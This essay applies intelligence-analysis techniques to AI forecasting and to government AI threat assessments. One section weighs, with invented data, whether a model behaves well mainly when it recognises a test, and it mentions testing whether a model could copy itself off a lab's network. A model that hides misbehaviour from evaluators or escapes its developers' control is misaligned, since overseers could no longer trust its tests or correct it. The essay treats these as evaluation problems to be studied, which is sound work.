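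Analysts also took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it had something to hide. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a disarmed Iraq was to obstruct them too. Suppose an analyst starts at 50 percent and thinks an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 90 percent of the time. If a disarmed Iraq would do so only 10 percent of the time, obstruction raises the estimate that Iraq is armed to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90 percent. But Saddam also had a reason to keep Iran unsure whether he was armed. If that would lead a disarmed Iraq to obstruct inspectors 80 percent of the time, the estimate rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53 percent.

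A key assumptions check might not have corrected the Estimate, since most of the analysts would probably have called the premise solid. The third step was the most likely to help, because it requires someone to describe what Iraq would look like if the premise were false, and the correct answer was that it would look much the same.

### A month of work by September 2027?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people take, and finds where the curve crosses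 50 percent.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours and that these double about every 3.6 months. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take log₂(167/27), or about 2.6, doublings. That is 9.5 months at the present pace, or about 18 months if the doubling time returned to seven months, roughly its average from 2019 to 2025.

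The judgment to check, "AI will be able to do a month of software work on its own by September 2027", depends on at least five premises. For each premise, the table shows how long the wait for this capability would be if only that premise failed.

| Premise | Rating | If it fails | Months from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues at its present pace | Caveated | Doubling slows to seven months | 18 |
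| The starting figure of 27 hours is right | Caveated | It is 2.3 times too high | 14 |
| Test tasks resemble real work | Unsupported | The horizon on real work is three hours | 21 |
| A 50 percent success rate is enough | Depends on the use | Users need 80 percent, and that horizon is a fifth as long | 18 |
| Computing power keeps growing | Solid for a year, then caveated | It stops growing, after supplying half of progress | 19 |

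The evidence for the trend is fairly good. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the times humans took on the tasks, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The people timed on the harder tasks may have been more skilled, but testing for that bias would require more of METR's data.

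A doubling time that was steady in past data can still change. It has already fallen from about seven months to under four, partly because labs expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewards for correct answers. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of labs' computing budgets, so it could grow much faster than the budgets did, but only for a while.

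*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rises more regularly with each doubling of task length. That is reassuring for a forecast starting at 27 hours, but the data become sparse well below that length. Only 31 of the 228 tasks METR was using in January took eight hours or more (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

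The starting figure is easy to leave off the list of assumptions because it looks like a fact. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual differences between people, would move horizon estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis cut recent models' horizon estimates by up to 20 percent. For a model released early in 2026, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but measuring a 167-hour horizon will require even longer ones. Timing three people on each of fifty month-long tasks would take about 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of one person's work.

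The weakest assumption is that the tests resemble real work. METR's longest horizons come from tasks that a computer can score, and models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests by METR. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

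OpenAI's records support the same conclusion. The company reported in November 2026 that when its staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed about 46 percent of them. If that puts the horizon on real research at about three hours, a one-month horizon is 5.8 doublings away. Reaching it would take 21 months at the present pace, and more than three years if each doubling takes seven months.

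Whether a 50 percent success rate is enough depends on who is using the model. A criminal looking for one security flaw can run it many times and ignore the failures. If a company lets a model do ten jobs in a row without checking, all ten will succeed about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰), assuming failures are independent.

Computing power will almost certainly keep growing over the next nine months, because companies order chips and start data centres long before they use them. It is less clear how far better AI researchers could make up for a later shortage. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic without running into a compute limit. Davidson thinks this rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but a limit could still appear later.

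After the check, the evidence supports only part of the original judgment. It supports a forecast that METR's tests will show a one-month horizon between autumn 2027 and mid-2028, if METR can still measure one that long, but not the claim that AI will do a month of real research alone by then.

### The sceptics' premises

Sceptical forecasts also need a key assumptions check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with the records of OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. A forecaster could conclude from this that AI won't do a month of research alone before 2030.

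That conclusion assumes that the labs' records measure what models can do, but the records also reflect what staff ask for. As models improve, people give them harder jobs, and some jobs are impossible because a file is missing or the instructions are wrong. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94 percent of the others (0.80/0.85) to reach 80 percent overall. Naam's figures imply an 80 percent horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, yet the company's agents complete nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours. A gap that wide suggests that many short tasks fail for reasons unrelated to length. Naam discusses impossible tasks in an addendum, so the premise is at least visible, but it deserves a caveat.

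The premise that four months of slow growth will continue is weaker, because four months covers about one doubling at METR's pace and a single model release can change the result.

A third premise is that OpenAI and Google are typical, but Anthropic may be further ahead. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic, which estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the premise holds.

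Sceptics and believers also both assume that equal steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index mean equal gains in ability. Naam's extrapolations and METR's estimate for Anthropic each use a version of this index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An index like this can rank models reliably without showing how much better one is than another. If the assumption is wrong, "33 times" and "twice as fast" don't mean quite what they appear to.

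Forecasters can also overcorrect, as the analysts did on Iraq. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November the longest horizon was 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but the January forecast looks better now than it did in March.

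### Will oversight have time to adapt?

Many plans for governing AI assume that progress will be gradual and visible enough for oversight to keep up. A 2026 forum essay that applies intelligence methods to AI calls this assumption the equivalent of believing, before September 11, that a nonstate group couldn't organise a sophisticated surprise attack on the United States. The essay recommends that analysts judge AI systems by capability, because the systems' intentions are so unclear. It also recommends working through the worst plausible trends and using structured techniques to expose the analysts' own mind-set. It estimates that AI will do most leading AI research sometime between 2027 and 2030.

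The comparison accurately describes how an unwritten premise works. If officials take gradual progress for granted, they will treat each surprising result as a curiosity and see no reason to change the plan. September 11 fits less well, because the agencies had not dismissed al-Qaeda. An item in the President's daily brief of 6 August 2001 was titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". RAND researchers who interviewed intelligence analysts thought the post-mortems were right to focus mainly on relations between the CIA and the FBI, though analysis mattered too. The hijackers were also hiding, whereas AI companies advertise most of their progress.

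*The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a 1983 panel, set up by the agency's director, that studied judgments made before major surprises. The panel traced the worst errors to forecasts of a single outcome based on the conventional wisdom of the time, and called the result a "prejudice toward continuity". The assumption that oversight will keep up with AI is a prejudice of this kind.

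Analysts can test the premise that smooth progress leaves time to respond by comparing how fast AI improves with how fast institutions act. If a government takes 18 months to write a rule, the time horizon grows 32-fold in that period at a doubling time of 3.6 months, and sixfold at seven months. Even perfectly smooth progress could be too fast for the government to keep up. A lab that can change its own safeguards in three weeks faces growth of only about 15 percent in that time, even at the faster rate. The premise is therefore unsupported for legislation but reasonable, with caveats, for a lab's internal controls.

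The essay's claim about visibility, that there is no evidence oversight will have time, goes too far, because forecasters have predicted many benchmark scores fairly well a year ahead. But the most important evidence is not always public. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's redacted report that the company had already crossed it. If informed readers can't tell whether a company has crossed a threshold, a regulator can't rely on noticing in time.

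The essay also argues that monitoring AI is worth paying for even if the danger turns out to be small, because it costs little compared with a catastrophe. This is a good argument for monitoring, but supporters of invading Iraq argued in much the same way for an expensive war, so the consequences of being wrong need to be listed as a separate premise.

### What the check can miss

A team can list only the premises it is aware of. In the foreword to Heuer's book, Douglas MacEachin, who once ran the CIA's analysis, describes failed forecasts in which analysts reasoned validly from entirely plausible premises. Expertise doesn't prevent such failures, and can make them worse when everyone on the team learned the subject from the same people. Beebe and Pherson recommend inviting outsiders. A team forecasting rapid AI progress should include a sceptic who has watched AI agents fail at ordinary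 office work, and a team of sceptics should include someone who uses the newest models every day.

A key assumptions check would sometimes find an assumption in the forecasting question itself. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a badly framed question. Analysts who started there could have checked every later step and still missed the mistaken assumption that the weapons existed. "When will AI reach a one-month horizon?" has a similar flaw, because it assumes that AI will reach one and that the horizon is the right thing to measure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues do better in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) by stating an assumption that many forecasters leave out. They expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, but only if nobody deliberately slows development by much.

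Long lists cause a different problem. Scott Roberts, a security analyst, had a language model search a finished intelligence report for assumptions, and it produced about thirty of varying quality. Because it read the text in pieces, it also flagged points that the report supported with evidence elsewhere. An unranked list of thirty premises isn't much help to someone who has a week to investigate. *Key Assumptions Check / Assumption Mapping* describes a remedy that Mason and Mitroff formalised in 1981. They plotted each premise by importance and certainty, so that a team could start with the important, doubtful ones.

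If a forecast has numbers, the team can rank its premises more directly by changing one at a time and seeing how far the answer moves. In METR's forecast, replacing the test horizon with the one for real work adds more than eleven months, while correcting the starting figure adds about four. The team should therefore spend its week on records of real work before it refines the human timings. It should also ask which premises could fail together, as many of the National Intelligence Council's growth-dependent forecasts did in 2008. For example, a loss of investor confidence in AI would hold back both computing power and the trend.

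## Which forms of alternative analysis help, and how can they be used on AI?

Alternative analysis means deliberately examining explanations or futures other than the favoured one. It gets analysts to consider more outcomes, but there is little evidence that it makes their judgments more accurate. The best-tested technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, has mostly failed to improve accuracy in experiments. It can still help an AI lab decide which test to run next.

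### Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate argues against a judgment that the rest of the team accepts. The advocate looks for the weakest premises in the draft and uses the same evidence to build the best case for a different conclusion. The team must then answer that case or change the draft.

American intelligence agencies became interested in devil's advocacy after the October 1973 war. Two days before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the agencies' joint watch report had called a major war "unlikely for the immediate future". William Colby, then head of the CIA, told Henry Kissinger that analysis needed "an automatic challenge" to the consensus. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how the plan for a permanent advocate stalled. Colby's staff interviewed senior managers, and most opposed it. Some said everyone would know the advocate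 was playing a role, which would push the advocate towards ever more extreme positions. One officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary case that the agencies didn't believe.

In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson proposed, as a compromise, that the agencies normally appoint a devil's advocate only if a paper was unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do serious damage if it was wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on this, but it would be a sensible rule for an AI lab. Since nobody can argue against every line of a long risk report, a lab could appoint an advocate to argue against the judgment that a model is safe to release.

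In some academic studies, using a devil's advocate didn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in their original view, perhaps because they felt they had dealt with the objections (cited in Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*). Someone who really disagrees is probably more useful. Richard Shryock, who led many of the agencies' postmortems in the 1970s, wanted challengers who didn't share the analysts' preconceptions and hadn't read all the current intelligence. An AI lab could give its test results to an outside researcher who thinks releasing the model is a mistake.

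### Team B

In a competing-teams exercise, two groups use the same evidence to argue for different answers to the same question, then debate them. The most famous example began in August 1975, when the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, asked for a competing analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. CIA director William Colby put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

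There were three exercises. In each, the A team consisted of analysts already working on that year's Estimate, and Bush and a committee of the board chose the B team. According to Marchio, the B teams on Soviet air defences and missile accuracy worked constructively and attracted no publicity. The third B team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, covered the much broader subject of Soviet objectives. It produced what Marchio calls "a lengthy polemic", which soon leaked.

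People still disagree about whether Pipes's team was right. Pipes maintained that the agencies had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, a well-known analytic error called mirror imaging. But some of the team's own forecasts were far too high. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the real number. It also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed one anyway. Once a team treats missing evidence as a possible sign of concealment, hardly any finding can change its mind.

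Heuer thought structured debates were useful but disliked naming them after Team B, which reminded him of "predictable failure and entrenched warfare". The two quieter exercises suggest a better approach. Missile accuracy is a narrow question that measurements can help settle, whereas a debate about Soviet intentions could go on for years. An AI lab should therefore ask its teams something like "Could this model copy itself out of our network?" rather than "Is this model dangerous?" The teams should also agree beforehand which test results would count against each side.

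### Red teams and premortems

Red teams often take an adversary's side, but some have a broader job. Two days after the September 11 attacks, George Tenet, then head of the CIA, ordered the creation of a "red cell" to write papers that would provoke thought but did not have to be authoritative. According to *Red Teaming* (2019), a guide that covers military and intelligence work, not everyone can do the job well, and a red team needs training, the right people and "top cover", meaning support from senior leaders.

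In AI, red teaming usually means trying to make a model misbehave. This can expose flaws in the model, but it doesn't test the reasoning in the lab's assessment, so a lab also needs people to challenge that reasoning. For example, if testers try for two weeks and fail to get useful hacking help from a model, the challengers should ask what that shows about whether criminals could get it in six months.

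The premortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, is quicker. The team imagines a future date by which its judgment has turned out to be badly wrong. Each member writes down possible reasons alone, and the team then pools them and changes the assessment or adds checks to address the most plausible. A lab that is about to call the theft of its model unlikely could start from "It is June 2028, and a foreign government has been running our model for a year." Writing alone first helps junior staff, who may know about a weak password system but hesitate to contradict a director. The team still has to judge how likely each reason is, because a premortem only identifies possible causes of failure.

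### A matrix for one AI question

Heuer designed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from collecting support for the first explanation they like. Analysts list the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rate how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). They remove items that fit every hypothesis equally well and add up only the negative ratings. They treat the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most likely, then check whether that answer depends on one or two items and list future evidence that could change it.

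Suppose a lab's new model misbehaves in 2 percent of tests, down from 10 percent for the previous model. There are at least three possible main causes:

- **A:** the model is better aligned, so it behaves better everywhere.
- **B:** the model is better at recognising tests, and behaves well mainly when it detects one.
- **C:** the lab trained the model on similar tests, so it learned the right responses to those but changed little otherwise.

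All the evidence in this matrix is invented.

| Evidence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour fell from 10% to 2% of tests | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The model's written reasoning mentions being tested more often | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| It misbehaves in only 2% of tests of a completely new kind | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| It misbehaves in 6% of tests copied from real work, which are harder to recognise | −1 | +1 | +1 |
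| Monitors find less misbehaviour than before in real use | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−1** | **−1** | **−3** |

The first row prompted the lab's question, but it can't help choose between the three hypotheses because it fits them all. Noticing this is probably the exercise's greatest benefit. The matrix also makes C look unlikely, but A and B tie because the scoring rule leaves out positive ratings, including the strong evidence for B in the second row.

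A better method is to estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, and then multiply.

| Evidence | If A | If B | If C |
|---|---|---|---|
| More mentions of being tested | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| 2% on new kinds of tests | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 6% on realistic tests | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Less misbehaviour in real use | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| **Product** | **5.8%** | **17.0%** | **0.8%** |
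| **Probability, if all three began equal** | **24%** | **72%** | **4%** |

The last row divides each product by the sum of all three. B is now well ahead, but the calculation assumes the four items are independent under each hypothesis. The mentions of testing and the result on realistic tests both partly measure test recognition, so they may overlap. Without the first item, B falls to 53 percent.

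The lab should therefore look for a new test on which A and B predict different results, which would be far more useful than arguing about the existing ratings. For example, researchers can sometimes weaken a model's internal representation that it is being tested. Suppose the lab thinks there is an 80 percent chance that this would increase misbehaviour if B is true, but only a 10 percent chance if A or C is true. An increase would then raise the probability of B from 72 to 95 percent, and no increase would lower it to 36 percent.

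The last piece of evidence also matters because it counts against B. If the lab treated good behaviour in real use as further proof that the model was hiding something, it would be repeating Team B's mistake about the submarines.

### What the experiments found

The best test of the technique is a randomized trial with fifty British intelligence analysts. Half of them learned the technique in a half-day session and then used it, while the others worked in their own way. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) and *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) report different parts of the results.

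The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and twelve facts about the man, such as his languages. He most likely belonged to the Conda, with a probability of 46 percent, although another tribe was larger.

| Result | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
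| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between the rated and actual usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The differences in error and in the totals could be due to chance, but they give no sign that the training helped. Random numbers would have had an average error of 33 points. The trained analysts were much better at seeing which facts were useful, but this didn't improve their probabilities. One likely reason is that the matrix has no place for starting probabilities, such as those implied by the size of each tribe. The trained analysts also struggled with the method, and only one of the 25 applied the scoring rule consistently.

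The trial was limited because its analysts averaged only 14 months' experience and its task was closer to a statistics exercise than to a real intelligence problem. But other tests have been mixed or negative. Artner and colleagues describe a study from 2000 in which structured hypothesis testing improved accuracy in one of two experiments. They also describe a 2004 experiment in which the technique reduced confirmation bias, the habit that Heuer wanted to break, but only among people without an intelligence background. In an experiment based on the Iraq weapons case, the version that the Cabinet Office teaches British analysts had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on how much the order of the evidence swayed people.

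Analysts may also have less of this bias than the technique's designers feared. In a later study of 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets, about two-thirds weighed the evidence both for and against each hypothesis without being told to, and about a fifth relied only on supporting evidence.

Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made a more general objection in 2018, that agencies have no reliable way to tell when a technique overcorrects, according to a summary by the University of Texas at Austin. This matters for analysts who are already underconfident, as the Canadian analysts were. The four also doubted that breaking a problem into many small ratings reduces error, because each rating adds some random error.

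Simple arithmetic worked better than training. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100 percent. For example, 20, 30, 40 and 30 add up to 120, so each loses 5. This cut the average error by 35 percent. Averaging the adjusted figures of all fifty analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent, from 23 points to 9. Part of this gain was mechanical, since averaging random numbers also reduced the error. But averaging the analysts' figures also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not. Averaging the figures of two or three analysts achieved most of the reduction in error, so even a small lab could have three people estimate the likelihoods separately, adjust each person's figures to add up to 100 percent, and average the results.

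### Is transparency enough?

RAND's review looked at finished intelligence reports instead of experiments. Artner and colleagues found structured techniques in 6 of 29 CIA papers, 4 of 14 National Intelligence Council products and 8 of 20 papers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Analysts who used the techniques generally considered more outcomes and implications, while the others tended to assume that present trends would continue. However, the reviewers could see which papers used them, and offices may choose structured techniques for subjects that are already open-ended. The reviewers also didn't check whether the papers proved accurate.

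Defenders reply that these techniques serve purposes besides accuracy. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that their main value is clearer reasoning that others can inspect and defend. The techniques leave a record that reviewers can compare with events, which helps analysts improve. This is a strong argument for using them in AI assessments, because staff turnover is high and a lab may need to know two years later why it called a model safe. Gustafson also claims that the discipline reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgment, which is plausible but unproven.

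Transparency also depends on what analysts publish. RAND's reviewers found that most of the scenario papers in the mixed sample didn't explain how the scenarios were developed. A completed matrix can also look rigorous even when its ratings are arbitrary. The reviewers warned against "box-checking", and The Cipher Brief's contributor similarly worried about tradecraft becoming routine. The contributor thinks AI tools can now test competing hypotheses at scale. That would save time, but it would also make it easy to produce matrices that nobody has thought about. A lab could guard against this by requiring every matrix to lead to a test that someone will run or a change to the assessment.

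### Why detailed scenarios seem likely

Scenario writers usually combine drivers into several stories about a target year, as the National Intelligence Council did. They should then list indicators for each story and set a date to check them, but many stop after writing the stories.

Detail helps readers imagine a scenario, but it also makes the scenario less likely to come true in full. If a scenario has ten developments, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰). Readers tend to judge its likelihood by how well the parts fit together. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group typically put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations at about 0.14 percent. Another group put the chance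 of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations at about 0.47 percent. An invasion and a break together cannot be more likely than a break alone, but the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

Dividing an event into parts also makes it seem more likely, as Horowitz and Tetlock warned. Mandel and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' separate estimates of the chance of a terrorist attack by al-Qaeda and by others added up to 2.4 times the estimate students gave for an attack by anyone. A report that describes four vivid AI disasters could therefore make readers think disaster is much more likely, even if it includes no new evidence.

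Some scenario experts avoid probabilities because readers may ignore any future labelled unlikely. According to Artner and colleagues, intelligence analysts disagree about whether to use them. One CIA paper in their review identified the most likely outcome and described two alternatives, which seems a reasonable compromise. If writers give every scenario a probability, they should include "none of these" and make the total 100 percent.

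### Three sets of AI scenarios

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a mostly month-by-month story about a fictional AI company. AI takes over the company's research during 2027, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, a race with China leads to human extinction. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, although only a few hold power.

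*AI 2030 Scenarios*, which Britain's Government Office for Science developed around the time of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, is closer to the Global Trends approach. It combines five uncertainties, including AI's capability, its safety and who controls it, into five futures. They range from "Unpredictable Advanced AI" to "AI Disappoints".

For the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (July 2026), Jessica Brandt, Adam Segal and their colleagues surveyed more than 350 experts from around the world. The experts rated, from 0 to 100, how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI would be in 2035 and how coherent its governance would be. The two scales make a grid with four possible worlds.

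| Scenarios | Probabilities | Indicators | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | For some milestones, not for the whole story | Many dated, measurable events | Month by month |
| *AI 2030 Scenarios* | None | Uncertainties to watch, without thresholds | 2030 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Shares of experts, not probabilities | Events that would change the experts' answers, without deadlines | 2035 |

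*AI 2027* is the most detailed of the three, which makes it the least likely to come true exactly as written but also the easiest to check. It forecast that AI agents would score 85 percent on the software test SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was still only about 81 percent at the end of that year. In early 2026, its authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that the quantities they could measure had moved at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the other predictions were on schedule. In the story, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, that would take about 35 months and happen around March 2028.

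That calculation assumes the slower pace continues, but progress in 2026 has been fast. The grading is still a good example for other scenario writers because readers can use it to work out how far to adjust the dates, though it can't show whether either ending is likely.

The British scenarios included "AI Disappoints", so officials had to plan for slow progress when excitement about ChatGPT was high. AI's results in mathematics and software since then are strong evidence against that scenario. But the government hadn't said in advance which result would rule it out, so an official who prefers it can still argue that the disappointment will come later.

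Experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey don't consider its four worlds equally likely. More than 80 percent rated the coherence of AI governance in 2035 below 50, so fewer than a fifth expect either of the two worlds with coherent rules. They disagreed much more about how many actors would be able to build frontier models. About 46 percent expected only two or three, and 54 percent expected dozens. Only 10 percent chose a score between 40 and 60, so an average would describe a future that hardly any of them expect. The question's wording may have widened the split, because it isn't clear where someone who expects eight or ten actors should put the slider.

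These percentages show the share of experts who chose each side of the scale, not the probability of each world. If every expert thought a world with dozens of actors was 51 percent likely, all of them might choose that side, and the result would look like certainty. The survey should have asked each expert for the probability of each world.

Its list of events is more useful. More than 60 percent of the experts said that a serious AI accident would concentrate capabilities, and more than 70 percent said it would make governance more coherent. More than 65 percent thought that a major open-source release would spread capabilities. But an event that would change the future isn't necessarily a good sign of which future is coming. If a serious accident is equally likely with three leading developers or thirty, analysts would learn little from one about how many there would otherwise have been.

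A better indicator is one that is likely in one world and unlikely in the other. For example, analysts might watch whether, by the end of 2028, companies in at least six countries have built models within six months of the frontier. Suppose they give this a 60 percent chance if capabilities will spread and a 10 percent chance if capabilities will stay concentrated. If they started from even odds and it happened, the probability of spreading would rise to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86 percent. If it didn't happen by the deadline, the probability would fall to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or 31 percent. Officials would then know seven years before 2035 which world to plan for more.

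## How do government assessments of AI measure up?

American intelligence agencies gave no probabilities for AI in their latest annual threat assessment, so hardly any of their AI judgments could turn out wrong. An international group of scientists was much more careful about evidence, but its summary is vague about likelihood. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a probability for almost every judgment, and its forecast has done well so far, though mostly on easy questions.

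The U.S. Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment (March 2026) has about one page on AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the science for the governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) covers only hacking. ICD 203 applies only to the Annual Threat Assessment, but its standards are a reasonable test for anyone who advises governments on uncertain dangers.

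| What ICD 203 asks about | U.S. Intelligence Community | Bengio and colleagues | NCSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | The next year, but the AI page refers to "the coming years" | The present, with scenarios to 2030 | May 2025 to 2027 |
| Quality of the evidence | Not described | Described risk by risk, with the gaps | Types of source named but not rated |
| Probability | None | "Likely" in places, with no range in the summary | A standard term for almost every judgment |
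| Confidence | None | Uncertainty described in words | None |
| Alternatives | None | Four scenarios | One condition, that defences lag behind |
| Changes since the last edition | None mentioned | Listed, with reasons for the narrower scope | Earlier assessment mentioned, changes not listed |

### One page on AI

The American agencies call AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and expect its effect on every industry to grow. They report that armed forces have already used it to help choose targets and speed up decisions, and say it could also help design weapons, influence cyber operations and make drones more autonomous. They name China as the most capable competitor. The only date on the page is 2030, which is China's goal for overtaking the United States rather than the agencies' forecast.

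These statements are too vague to score, like most of the AI forecasts in Global Trends 2040. The agencies promise in the introduction to focus on the next year, but they don't say on the AI page what they expect to happen by March 2027.

The agencies were more specific elsewhere in the same document. They judged that in 2026 China would "probably" keep seeking unification with Taiwan without a war, and projected that the missiles threatening the United States would increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The page on quantum computing has no probability words either, so the agencies may have a general problem assessing new technologies. The National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more detail in classified form, and its classified judgments on AI may be better. But secrecy can't fully explain the missing probabilities, because the agencies published them for subjects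 as sensitive as China's plans for Taiwan.

The agencies also discussed AI separately from the threats it could affect most. They didn't mention it in their pages on cyber attacks, though on the day they released the assessment, then-Director Tulsi Gabbard told senators that extortionists had used "an AI tool" the previous August against targets that included governments and emergency services. In their pages on weapons of mass destruction, they mentioned synthetic biology and gene editing but not AI. A month before the assessment, Bengio and colleagues had reported that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

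This gap soon mattered, because in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An assessment of the coming year should have covered a change that might be so close. One likely reason for the omission is that the assessment deals with foreign threats, while American companies build most of the leading models.

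Some AI threats largely disappeared from the US intelligence agencies' threat assessment without explanation. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the last three editions. In 2024 the agencies used a probability term, writing that governments were "likely" to use generative AI to repress critics abroad, and they also warned about fake content. In 2025 they mentioned Russian deepfakes but paid more attention to Russia's use of AI on the battlefield. In 2026 they gave AI more space but said almost nothing about its use in disinformation or election interference, although they still listed disinformation among Russia's methods.

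ICD 203 tells analysts to explain changes like this, and one sentence would have been enough. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the agencies now think the danger is smaller, looked into it less, or left it out because the subject had become politically awkward. Each explanation would mean something very different to an official deciding whether to keep paying for election security.

Outside reviewers didn't always notice these faults. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) criticized the agencies for hedging on the most pressing threats, such as current cyber operations and the most likely crisis over Taiwan, but approved of their attention to AI. It is easier to praise an agency for covering a subject than for making a testable judgment about it, because critics may later find the judgment wrong.

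A National Intelligence Estimate would suit AI better than one page in a survey of every threat, because it would record which agencies disagreed and why. It isn't clear whether Congress has ever required an Estimate on advanced AI, or whether one exists, since the National Intelligence Council could have written it in secret.

### Stronger on evidence than on odds

More than thirty people, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the International AI Safety Report. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. Companies, civil society groups, senior researchers and a panel nominated by countries and international organisations then reviewed a combined draft. The writers had the final say. The United States is not named among the 32 countries and organisations that nominated panel members, although several American universities and AI companies took part in other ways.

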